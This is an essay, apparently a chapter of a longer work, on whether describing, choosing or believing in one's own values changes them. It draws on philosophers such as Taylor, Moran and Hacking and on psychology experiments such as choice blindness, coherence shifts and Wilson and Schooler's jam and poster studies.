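Degrees of belief can remove some of these problems. In another case, from Greaves, the more confident Alice is, the less likely her insecure boss is to promote her. If her confidence is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The relation is the same as for the woman embarrassed by her love of admiration, so a confidence of 0.5 is again accurate, and it also gives the smallest expected squared error. Middling confidence doesn't help in Helms's game, because being agnostic guarantees a win.

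The woman who was ashamed of wanting admiration is in an easier position than Helms's player, because shame takes time to change what she cares about. She can correctly believe that she loves admiration now and expect that noticing this will make her love it less later. She would face Helms's problem only if believing that she loves admiration made her stop loving it immediately.

### Values that take years to change

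A self-fulfilling belief is harder to justify when it takes time to come true. Suppose the woman values teaching at only 0.3 tonight, on the scale from 0 to 1, but would come to value it at 0.8 within three years if she believed she already did. When she first adopts the belief, she has evidence only for the forecast that she will value teaching at 0.8 in three years. Velleman's argument allows her to believe this forecast, but not that she values teaching that much tonight.

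On Antill's definition, whether a belief is self-fulfilling also depends on when someone holds it. A tennis player's belief that she will win might help her if she holds it during the match, but not if she holds it hours before. Similarly, the woman needs to be clear about which date her belief concerns. "I will love teaching in three years" could be true from the moment she believes it, even while "I love teaching" is still false.

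Perhaps she could believe only the forecast, "I will come to love this." But that may not get her through a dull first winter with the trainees, whereas "I am a teacher at heart" might. If so, she would have to hold the belief that would change her while it was false. A rule that added up her accuracy over her whole life might still recommend holding that belief, if doing so made her later values much easier to predict. This is the same kind of trade that Emily makes with the children, except that the woman accepts errors now for accuracy later.

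Her belief may also make the change more likely without guaranteeing it. If it raised her chance of coming to love teaching from 20 to 60 per cent, she would still have no good reason to be certain after adopting it. Antill reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs that are enough to make themselves true, and he notes that in many real cases it is unclear how much difference a belief makes. Unlike in the millionaire example, where you are told exactly what your belief will earn you, nobody can tell the woman what effect her belief will have.

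She can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding what to do instead of what to believe. The insomniac can't fall asleep just by intending to, but he can go to bed and turn off the light. Likewise, she can intend to spend a year working with two trainees without believing either that she values teaching or that she doesn't, and then see how much she cares about it. This would not be enough if, like the runner, she needed the confidence itself.

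All this assumes that the belief causes the value to change. Richard Moran's account of making up one's mind may suggest instead that accepting "I value teaching" is already part of valuing it. If so, some of the change would happen immediately, and she would not have to believe something false while waiting for that part of the change.

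## Can putting a value into words be part of having it?

If the woman's conclusion changed her values only by leading her to take on trainees, an order from her manager might have had the same effect. The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks words can also change some feelings and commitments directly. On his view, how a person understands such a state is part of the state, so it changes when she comes to understand it differently.

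### Taylor on guilt

Taylor develops this view in *Self-Interpreting Animals* and *What Is Human Agency?*, two essays collected in 1985. One of his examples is a feeling of guilt that someone comes to see as false. Suppose a man feels guilty about living abroad while his parents grow old. After a long talk with his sister, he realises that he has wronged nobody and mostly misses his parents. His guilt consisted partly in seeing himself as having done wrong, so when he stops seeing himself that way, he feels something else, perhaps relief or homesickness. A toothache, by contrast, would have hurt just as much whatever he thought about it. Taylor concludes that a feeling like guilt is not a "fully independent object" that a description could match or fail to match, the way a tape measure reading can match the length of a table.

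The same could be true of commitments. Taylor distinguishes wanting something more from thinking it higher or worthier, which he calls strong evaluation. The woman might prefer an evening with her trainees to one at the cinema just as she prefers leek soup to tomato. But if she thinks that helping people think for themselves is a worthier way to spend her life than polishing slides, she must have some idea of what makes it worthier. If she lost every such idea, perhaps little would remain of her commitment except a habit of staying late.

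Taylor also thinks these emotions concern what matters to someone as a person, and she can't capture this by measuring it. According to *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals*, she has to put it into words. If so, a single number for how strongly the woman values teaching would miss much of what changes when she describes it differently.

Taylor denies that any description of a person will do, even though whichever one she accepts will help to make her what she is. Nobody can change her feelings at will by renaming them. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he says that people really can become clearer about themselves, though doing so also changes them. They can also be wrong about themselves. For Taylor, such an error is both a mismatch between a description and a fact and some form of self-delusion, bad faith or repression, so it affects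 what a person feels as well as what she knows.

For example, the woman might call her feeling a love of teaching because she can't bear to notice how eagerly she waits to be thanked. She could live by that description for years, but it wouldn't explain why she sulks all afternoon when a trainee thanks someone else. A deeper description would, and accepting it would change her again.

This standard is hard to apply. Someone who has just accepted a bad theory of herself can feel just as enlightened as someone who has accepted a good one, and the woman's friends might disagree about whether her sulking or her patience shows what she is really like. Taylor offers no independent measurement to settle the matter, and if he is right, none is possible.

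### Moran on describing and deciding

Richard Moran replied to Taylor in a 1988 article and at greater length in his book *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He accepts that people's understanding of themselves can change them, but he thinks Taylor's talk of "describing" and "interpreting" makes this sound like magic. A student in front of a Vermeer can describe it as a Rembrandt for an exercise without changing his mind about who painted it. Similarly, the woman can describe herself as a born teacher and stay as she was. A new description can change her only if she believes it, and she can't simply choose to believe it.

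Moran also separates a person's vocabulary from any particular thing she says with it. Someone who can only distinguish feeling good from feeling not so good will never have the emotional life of a character in Henry James. But a large vocabulary doesn't make a person right about herself, and it may help her produce more elaborate illusions.

Some descriptions become true when a person believes them. If a husband believes that his marriage is a failure, then to that extent it is one. If the woman believes that she is in two minds about teaching, she is. Moran notices that this works much better for unwelcome descriptions than for flattering ones. Believing that one is wholehearted can't make it so, because being wholehearted means having no doubts at all. Being ambivalent takes only some doubt, and a person who thinks she is ambivalent already has some. But that doubt may be as slight as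 a passing thought, and the woman can value teaching without being wholehearted about it, so she need not panic whenever she wonders whether she values it.

Other self-descriptions change a person without becoming true. Moran imagines a man who regards his own pride as sinful. Even if sin doesn't exist, he sees his wealth and good looks as temptations, so his pride is very different from that of a man who enjoys being proud. Nobody could describe his pride properly without mentioning what he thinks of it. His self-description therefore partly constitutes his state, as Taylor says, but it may still be false.

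Moran's main point is that "I don't know what I want" can express two different problems. The speaker may have a desire that she hasn't identified, in which case she needs to discover it. Or she may not have made up her mind, in which case the desire itself is unsettled and she needs to decide. Someone wondering what to wear tomorrow is usually in the second position. When she settles on the blue jacket, she knows what she will wear because she has decided, not because she has found an intention that was already there.

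This differs from Velleman's account, on which an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. According to Moran, the woman's knowledge of what she will do rests on her reasons for doing it, not on evidence that she will. When she asks this way whether she wants to teach, she thinks mostly about teaching, including whether the trainees gain much from it and whether it is worth her Sundays.

A person can also learn about his own attitudes as he would learn about a stranger's. Moran mentions a patient whose only reason for believing he is resentful is that his analyst has told him so. Even if the analyst is right and the patient fully believes him, the patient knows of his resentment only as an observer would. He can't yet express it as his own, or say what he resents and why.

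Moran sees no conflict between this and the ordinary view that there are facts about what people feel. The man abroad felt guilty before he spoke to his sister. He feels differently now, but his new understanding hasn't changed what he felt then. Moran adds that a person's attitudes ought to respond to what she thinks of them. If her desires never changed, whatever she concluded was worth wanting, they would be more independent of her opinions, but she would be worse off.

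One objection is that few people acquire their attitudes by deciding. Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, argues that Moran's account fits poorly with beliefs not formed by deliberation, and that it may be circular or lead to a regress even for beliefs that were. The woman's fondness for her trainees may likewise have developed gradually over a winter, without any decision. Moran does not claim that people usually deliberate explicitly. Replying to critics who found his view too rationalistic, Moran (2007) says that reason comes in many varieties, some more articulate than others. The woman may therefore already have been responding to reasons when she slowed down for a puzzled colleague. This is plausible, but then it is much harder to say when she decided anything.

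### Two verdicts on the late evenings

Suppose the woman goes through her calendar, counts eleven late evenings and concludes, "I must value teaching." She reasons as she would about a colleague, without asking whether teaching is worth caring about. On Moran's view, she has formed a hypothesis about herself, and believing it need not affect what she cares about. Taylor's view allows that if the conclusion makes sense of something she dimly felt on those evenings, accepting it already begins to change that feeling.

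Moran's distinction also exposes a gap in the FIAT hypothesis between imputing a goal to the woman's past behaviour and adopting that goal. She can recognise what she seems to have been doing without knowing whether it is worth doing. If she is deciding what to care about, she needs some reason to go on, or at least some sense that teaching is worthwhile, and she can't get that from the calendar alone.

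Suppose she never opens the calendar. She reads a book about apprentices, decides that passing on a skill is worth more than anything in her present job, and resolves to do it. For Moran, this could be how she forms the desire to teach. Taylor would still question whether her words express anything she feels. If every actual trainee bores her, he could call her self-deluded, while Moran could say that the attitude she endorses differs from the one the evidence suggests she has. Both would recognise that something has gone wrong, but on Moran's account she needn't have misdescribed herself, because she may have made a sincere decision that her feelings did not follow.

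They also differ about the evening when she first asked. *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* denies that things have a structure of meaning for a person independently of how she interprets them, which suggests that her answer helped to settle what those evenings meant to her. Moran would say that if she was undecided, her desire was unsettled, but if she was merely ignorant of it, there was a fact she could have got wrong. Moran's answer seems better, because people are sometimes undecided and sometimes ignorant. But she might not have been able to tell which she was. Wentworth and Lorell's compression test could in principle help, if a record survived of what she had enjoyed before that evening.

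Even when a decision is part of having a value, it can't be the whole of it. Someone who has just decided to make teaching part of her life lacks the habits and skills that a year of teaching would give her. Her position resembles what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which someone works towards a value that she does not yet fully grasp. "I have decided to make teaching part of my life" can be true as soon as she decides, but "I love teaching" may only become true later.

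### Descriptions from other people

People rarely invent the words they use for themselves. Doctors, officials and researchers sort people into kinds, and those people often learn which kind they are supposed to be. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Ian Hacking calls such people "moving targets" because investigating them changes them, so they are no longer quite the people the investigators first described. He calls this the looping effect and thinks it sometimes creates kinds of people that in a certain sense did not exist before.

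One of Hacking's cases is multiple personality. Hacking (1992) recounts in *Severals* that there were some anecdotes in the nineteenth century, a small flurry of cases in France after 1875, and a few more in America after 1900. Then, from about 1972, North America had what one psychiatrist called an epidemic. Cooper (2004) describes one part of the loop in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*. Patients with animal personalities, or personalities of the opposite sex, began to appear on American chat shows and in magazines, and growing numbers of new patients then arrived with similar symptoms, including some who barked.

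A patient could enter this loop by coming to believe that she had several personalities. But people can also change to escape a label. Words such as "alcoholic" carry a moral judgement, and an official classification can bring advantages or disadvantages, so someone may change her behaviour because she rejects the description. Looping therefore requires people to know how others classify them, but not to agree.

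Hacking once argued that this feedback makes kinds of people fundamentally unlike natural kinds such as copper or tigers. Cooper replies that classification changes natural things too. Judges at agricultural shows name some animals "Best in Show" and farmers breed from the winners, so pigs and sheep change in appearance over time. Hacking answers that people, unlike pigs, change because they are aware of how others describe them. Cooper agrees that only people change in this way, but points out that only bacteria are affected by antibiotics, and nobody thinks this prevents bacteria from forming natural kinds.

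Cooper then compares two ways ideas of beauty can "affect" something. A woman who sees pictures of the ideal figure may decide to slim and actually lose weight. The first Miss World looks rather plump in old photographs by today's standards, but the photographs haven't changed. She argues that multiple personality is like the first case, because the patients really did bark.

The same distinction applies to teaching. If the woman's firm starts calling everyone who explains things a "mentor", she becomes a mentor without changing. But if the title makes her take more trouble over her trainees until she cares how they turn out, she has changed, as the woman who lost weight did, and her concern is real even though a label helped to cause it.

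Another of Hacking's arguments bears more directly on whether a value needs words. He borrowed the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional only under a description. Someone cooking in a shared kitchen may be making dinner intentionally while getting in her flatmate's way by accident. Hacking inferred that new descriptions make new intentional actions possible, and with them new kinds of people. Cooper answers with the example of Ug, a caveman who lives before language. When Ug bangs flints together, he can surely intend to make a fire and not just a noise. We could find out which he intended by bringing him wood and seeing whether he smiled.

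Cooper allows exceptions, since nobody can promise or get married without using the right words, and some recipes are too complicated to cook without instructions. Allen, in *Kind Behaving Badly*, rejects the caveman example and argues that intentional action requires classification, though not necessarily in language. On that view, the caveman Ug must at least be able to tell fires from noises.

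If Ug can want a fire without a word for it, the woman could presumably care about other people's progress before she called it teaching. Her colleagues could test this much as they would test Ug, by seeing whether she looked pleased when someone no longer needed her help. So Taylor's view is implausible as a claim about every value, but much stronger for values that depend on complicated ideas. Ug could help a child with its flints, for example, but it is hard to see how he could be committed to a liberal education without words for the ideas involved.

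A loop doesn't have to continue forever, either. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, disputes Hacking's claim that looping makes the things classified inherently unstable, and offers biological kinds as counterexamples. A person's response to a label may also settle, so that "mentor" fits the woman and no longer changes her.

### When a score replaces a value

A description of a value can also be a number. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners with them. But John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily targets.

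Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing adopts a simpler version, often a number, from her surroundings. She doesn't adapt it, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. "The simplified version takes over," he says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

Someone can aim for a number without letting it replace her original value. If she wants to feel less stiff and clumsy after months at a laptop, she may aim for 8,000 steps a day because "feel better in my body" is hard to act on. If she stops every few months to ask whether the walking has helped, and would drop the target if it hadn't, she is still acting on her original value. John and Shelley, by contrast, seem to have stopped asking what the steps were for.

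Value capture seems to require neither a belief about oneself nor an incentive. Nguyen guesses that John and Shelley never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They need not have believed "I value steps above opera" either, and might have been embarrassed to hear it.

Incentives can change behaviour without changing values. Nguyen discusses Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's sociological study of how American law schools responded to the rankings in *US News and World Report*. Many schools had served local communities or pursued other missions that the rankings ignored. A school that kept to such a mission usually fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions. Their administrators may have regretted every step. Nguyen treats this as a case of bad incentives.

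He thinks the students were different. Some wanted a highly ranked school because employers care about rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to care about the rankings directly. Their evidence, online discussions among applicants, is suggestive but not decisive, because a ranking also gives strangers an easy way to compare schools. A better test would be to ask whether an applicant would still want the higher-ranked school if no employer would ever hear of the ranking.

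The incentives are even less obvious in the case of governments. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index. The committee behind it warned, in a long accompanying report, that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. Nobody was paying them, or John and Shelley, to care, though the governments may have wanted the prestige and John and Shelley presumably enjoyed meeting their targets, which are incentives of a kind.

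Value capture can also happen without a full change of values. Nguyen's definition requires the simple measure to dominate a person's reasoning, which it could do even if she didn't care about the measure for its own sake. Suppose John and Shelley learned that their Fitbits had been counting wrongly for years. If they simply laughed, they had probably fallen into a habit, but if they felt that they had wasted the holiday, the steps had come to matter to them.

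Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where a person still describes her values as she did before, but a measure determines how she applies them. He imagines an academic who would always say he cares about truth and understanding, but who judges each of his articles by how often it is cited and starts writing more like the ones that were cited often.

The same could happen to the woman if her firm began publishing the percentage of each mentor's trainees who pass their first exam. She wants her trainees to think for themselves, and would say so if asked. But when one of them brings her an odd, promising question three weeks before the exam, she tells him to leave it until afterwards, and when 90 per cent of her trainees pass, she feels she has taught well. She still describes her values the same way, so an interviewer who asked about them would miss the change. He would be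 more likely to notice it if he watched how she handled the trainee's question.

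## Do people come to want what they believe they chose?

When the woman counted her late evenings and concluded that she valued teaching, she was treating her own behavior as evidence about herself. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1960s, mostly by getting people to do or choose something and then asking what they like. The experiments involve smaller things than a vocation, such as faces, snacks and job offers. But unlike in the woman's case, experimenters can sometimes randomly assign what people believe about their own choices and then see what they want afterwards.

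### Watching oneself from outside

Daryl Bem proposed in the late 1960s that people often learn their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by noticing what they do and in what circumstances. He called this self-perception. For example, a woman who is asked whether she likes olives may think of the empty jars in her recycling and conclude that she must. Bem limited the idea to cases where a person's inner cues are weak or ambiguous, so it doesn't cover someone who can plainly feel that she is thirsty.

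He offered it as a rival to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their actions, and often relieve the discomfort by changing their minds. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid some of them to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. Students who got $1 for this later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than students who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie but $1 wasn't, so the students who got $1 felt uneasy and came to believe what they had said.

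Bem thought the result could be explained without the unease. A stranger who hears someone praise a task for $20 will suppose that the speaker did it for the money, but if the payment was only $1, the stranger will suppose that the speaker meant it. The students could have inferred their own opinions in the same way. When Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess the students' opinions, their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' answers.

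The two theories make nearly the same predictions, but dissonance requires an earlier attitude that the behaviour conflicts with. Self-perception can occur without conflict and works best where there was little prior attitude. This makes it closer to the FIAT hypothesis and to the strong reading, on which the woman had no settled value before she asked.

In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a much larger test of dissonance, run by 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 people. It used induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The researchers stressed to some writers that they were free to refuse and gave others no such choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the free writers will change their opinions more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. However,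 people who argued against their own opinion ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral.

This result counts against the dissonance account, which holds that free choice makes the inconsistency uncomfortable. An observer should also learn less about a writer's views from a required essay than from a freely written one, so the result doesn't support Bem's account much either. Perhaps the writers found some of their own arguments persuasive. The experiment measured opinions on only one issue, shortly after the essay, so it concerns a preference that may well have faded within days.

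### The foot in the door

In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the best-known evidence that a small act can lead to a larger one. They telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soaps. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing everything they used. About 53 per cent of those who had answered the questions agreed, against 22 per cent of women who had received no earlier call.

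In a second experiment, a visitor asked householders to put up a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, someone else asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. About 76 per cent of those approached about the small sign agreed to the large one, against 17 per cent of people who had not been asked for anything before. Nearly half agreed even when the first request had been to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had said yes once came to see themselves as the sort of person who helps with good causes.

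They didn't measure how anyone saw themselves, though, and other researchers have found smaller effects. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies in it found no effect or the opposite one. Jerry Burger concluded in 1999 that several processes were probably at work together, some of which make people less willing to help a second time. Two weeks is a fairly long gap, but the study only showed that people were still more willing to agree to a request. A householder might take the ugly sign because she cares more about road deaths than she did two weeks earlier, or because she finds it awkward to refuse.

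### Choices that reveal a taste

Jack Brehm measured liking more directly in his free-choice experiment (1956). Women rated some household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. Their ratings tended to rise for the chosen appliance and fall for the rejected one, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. Festinger's followers explained it as a way of reducing regret about the rejected appliance, while on Bem's theory a woman who sees that she took the toaster infers that she likes toasters.

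Later researchers found the same spread in young children, capuchin monkeys and patients with amnesia, who presumably had trouble remembering what they had chosen. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's taste had changed. They assumed only that a rating is an imperfect measure of a steady taste.

Suppose 270 people rate two paintings, A and B, out of 10. Ninety of them truly like A at 6 and B at 4, ninety like B at 6 and A at 4, and ninety like both at 5. Each rating is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. The experimenter wants people to face a difficult choice, so she keeps only those who gave both paintings a 5. One person in nine from each group will have done this, so she keeps ten from each.

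When these thirty people choose, the ten who prefer A take A, the ten who prefer B take B, and the other ten pick at random. Then all thirty rate the paintings again, and this time the errors average out. On average, the twenty with a real preference rate their chosen painting 2 points higher, and the ten without one rate the two paintings equally. Across the thirty, the gap has grown from 0 to about 1.3 points, although nobody likes either painting any more or less than before.

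Since the choice had no effect in this example, the same spread should appear even if people choose last. Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate paintings twice before choosing, and the ratings still spread apart in favour of the painting they later chose. A researcher therefore has to subtract this spread before attributing any change in ratings to the choice. If people who chose between the two ratings showed a gap of 1.7 points in the example, the choice would account for only 0.4 of it. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, cite several later experiments in which the spread was significantly larger when people chose between the two ratings.

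Another solution is to stop the choice from revealing anything. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people rated holiday destinations and then chose between two that had supposedly flashed up too briefly to see. Only nonsense symbols had appeared, so the choices were guesses. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they believed they had picked, though they didn't lower their ratings of the others. Some of the change was still there up to three years later. But people had rated the two destinations about equally to begin with, and they may have valued the same things in a holiday throughout.

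Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem, with a total of 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing something therefore seems to make people like it somewhat more, though this average does not show how long the liking lasts.

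However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports no support for an effect of choice alone in a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk. Perhaps a gamble with stated odds and prizes leaves little to reinterpret, whereas a painting can look better once someone looks for reasons to like it.

### The wrong face

In most of these experiments, people had made the choices they believed they made, so it is hard to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of believing they had chosen. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, separated the two with a card trick. The experimenter showed a participant photographs of two faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed her the other photograph and asked why she had chosen it. Most participants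 didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing that face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

In the 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues looked at what people preferred afterwards. Forty people, mostly students, saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter switched three faces for each participant. Participants noticed 11 per cent of the 120 switches immediately and another 9 per cent when they saw the original face again. In a further 13 per cent of cases, they said at the end that something had seemed odd. Even if all of these count as detections, two thirds of the switches went undetected.

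The participants then chose from every pair again, this time with no switches. Where there had been no switch before, they picked the same face 93 per cent of the time. After a switch, they did so 57 per cent of the time, and after an undetected switch only 44 per cent, so more often than not they chose the face they had first rejected. Finally, they rated the faces one by one on a 10-point scale. The faces they had first rejected averaged 5.2 if the experimenter had passed them off as the participant's choice, and 4.6 if not.

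The experimenter switched pairs at random, so the result comes close to passing Biggs's test. If these people had believed something different about their choices, they would have had different preferences. The 44 per cent figure is less secure than the 57 per cent figure, because people may tend to miss switches when they never cared much which face they got. The 57 per cent figure includes every switch, noticed or not.

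People also tend to like things more after looking at them for longer, and participants keep looking at the face in their hand while they explain their choice. In a second experiment, some people therefore held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it. They kept to their first choice 78 per cent of the time, while people in another group did so 62 per cent of the time after a switch. The false belief therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of looking. But the people who only looked did not have to give reasons, which may account for part of the difference.

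Choosing the same face 93 per cent of the time suggests that the people who accepted the wrong face had a preference to begin with. But in those cases too, the participant held a face, believed she had chosen it and often explained why. This could have strengthened a slight preference, in which case the 93 per cent overstates how strong the preference was beforehand.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found the opposite mistake. When people got the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected that outcome with great confidence, and this also changed their later preferences.

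Johansson and colleagues think self-perception explains choice blindness better than dissonance does. In a related experiment, people's pupils widened, a sign of surprise, when they noticed a switch but not when they missed one. Someone who notices no conflict presumably has no discomfort to relieve. This argument is reasonable, but pupil size is a rough measure of discomfort. Bem's self-perception theory also has trouble explaining the 2024 essays, because an onlooker should learn less about a writer from an essay written under orders than from one written freely.

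### A week later

The second choices and ratings of faces all came within one session, so they could reflect a passing preference. In an experiment by Taya and colleagues, false feedback about choices between faces changed preferences in the short term but had no effect a week later.

Changes in political opinions lasted longer. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at Lund University how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as that the state should take over schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person on a tablet, which had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a policy appeared to have opposed it. Half of the participants only read out and confirmed their answers, and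 the other half also explained them. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

Participants rated the same issues again a few minutes later and once more after about a week. Opinions had shifted in both groups, but considerably more among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People with stronger analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

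A participant who explains why the state should run schools may become surer that this is her opinion, or she may just find her own argument persuasive. The people who wrote essays in the 2024 experiment also moved towards a position they had argued for, even though they knew it wasn't theirs. So the smaller shift in the group that only confirmed its answers is better evidence of what a false belief about oneself can do.

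Even a shift that lasts a week may not change a person's values. Someone who cares about equal schooling might want the state to run schools because some councils are poor, or want councils to run them because they know the local children. If she switches from one policy to the other, she may still care about equal schooling as much as before. Strandberg and colleagues themselves cite a large study in which people's party loyalties stayed the same for almost four decades.

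### Making up one's mind

In the studies so far, people came to like something more after they chose it or believed they had, but some of the change happens before the choice. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) had 28 students rate various features of jobs and then choose between two imaginary offers. One paid $40,800 and had generous holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $39,400 and had very little holiday, but came with a private office and an 18-minute commute. By the time the students had decided, they thought better of their chosen job's good features and minded its drawbacks less. Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift, because people's opinions of the features come to fit the decision they are reaching. Earlier experiments had found that most of the shift happens before the decision.

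A week later, the students' ratings of how desirable the features were no longer differed significantly from their original ratings. Their ratings of importance had not quite returned to their original level. On a scale from 0 to 8, the considerations for and against their eventual choice had both started at an average of 5.7. The two averages were about 1.3 points apart at the moment of decision and still about 0.4 apart after a week, though with so few students the remaining gap could be chance. In a second experiment with 82 students, the shifts had disappeared within 15 minutes in three of the four groups.

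Coherence shifts also exaggerated preferences the students already had, whereas the switched faces reversed them. If the woman is deciding whether to train as a teacher, she may feel for an afternoon that long holidays matter enormously and salary hardly at all, and a week later be puzzled that she felt that way. But Simon and colleagues expect shifts to last longer when a decision is unfamiliar or when a person keeps going back to it. Both are true of her decision, and unlike their students, she has something at stake.

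In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had some participants rate two snacks while choosing between them. The ratings had already moved apart by then, and after the choice they moved partway back.

In their 2021 experiments, Lee and Holyoak also asked people how pleasurable and how nutritious each snack was, and both ratings shifted to favour the snack each person chose. How nutritious a snack is doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so part of the apparent change in preference may be a change in what people believe about the snacks.

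Feelings can shift in the same way. Simon, Stenstrom and Read found in *The Coherence Effect* that when people judged a complicated social situation, their liking for those involved, their emotions and the outcome they hoped for came to fit their verdict. When the researchers manipulated people's feelings towards one of those involved, their other judgments of the case also shifted. Sympathy for one person in one dispute is closer to caring about something than a rating of a cubicle is, but it is still much narrower than a value.

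### Two hundred choices between snacks

Small shifts might also add up. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, from nothing to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs of them. People picked the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. When the same pair came up twice, they were more likely to choose the same snack if the two occasions were close together, so some of the mismatch came from preferences drifting during the session rather than from random error.

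Zylberberg and colleagues modelled the drift by raising a snack's value each time someone chose it and lowering the rejected snack's value by the same amount. An adjustment of about 18 cents per choice fit the data best. If someone chose crisps over pretzels when both were worth $1.50 to her, the crisps would rise to $1.68 and the pretzels would fall to $1.32, so she would be more likely to choose crisps next time. The adjusted values predicted people's choices better than their original prices did. They also predicted how long people took to choose, although the researchers had not used decision times to calculate the values.

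This doesn't show that choosing caused the change, even though each choice seems to strengthen the preference. Perhaps a picture of chips reminded someone that she wanted something salty, and the craving lasted for the next twenty choices. She would then keep picking salty snacks, and their value to her would seem to rise with each choice, even if no choice influenced the next. Zylberberg and colleagues found that a model in which such states of mind carry over produces much the same pattern. The same uncertainty applies to the woman's winter with her trainees. Each good session may have made the next more attractive, or she may have been in the mood for teaching since October.

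## Do questions and introspection change preferences?

The people in the last set of experiments had made a choice, or believed they had. But people can also examine their values without having a choice to interpret. For example, a friend might ask the woman why she likes teaching, and she might try to answer honestly. Psychologists have tested whether trying to answer a question like this can change how much a person likes something, mostly with jam, posters and bottles of wine.

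### Reasons for liking jam

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of expert tasters. The experts had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to a teaching video by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel. After tasting, half of the students wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote why they had chosen their degree subject. An experimenter threw these pages away, and the students then rated the jams anonymously.

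The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report the results in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of students who had not explained themselves, but only 0.11 with those of students who had given reasons, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a second study by Wilson and Schooler, 243 students chose college courses. Those who first analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, as did those who went through every feature of every course.

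These results show that giving reasons changed what people said they preferred, but not that their new preferences were mistaken. A student who prefers the 45th-ranked jam hasn't made a mistake if she enjoys eating it.

### Posters after three weeks

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's later satisfaction as the standard instead. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats with captions such as "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After all the women had rated the posters, the experimenter surprised them by letting each take one home, and left the room while they chose.

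Of the 21 women who had not given reasons, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh. Only 14 of the 22 who had given reasons did so, and the other eight took a cat or the balloon. On a scale from 1 to 9, the women who had given reasons also rated the balloon cartoon higher on average than those who had not (6.2 versus 3.9) and the Monet lower (6.6 versus 7.5).

About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned to ask whether the women still had their posters, had hung them up and meant to keep them, how much they liked them, and what they would sell them for. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, scoring −0.26 on a combined scale with an average of zero, while the others scored 0.26. Before choosing, however, they had rated the poster they later picked at least as highly as the others had rated theirs.

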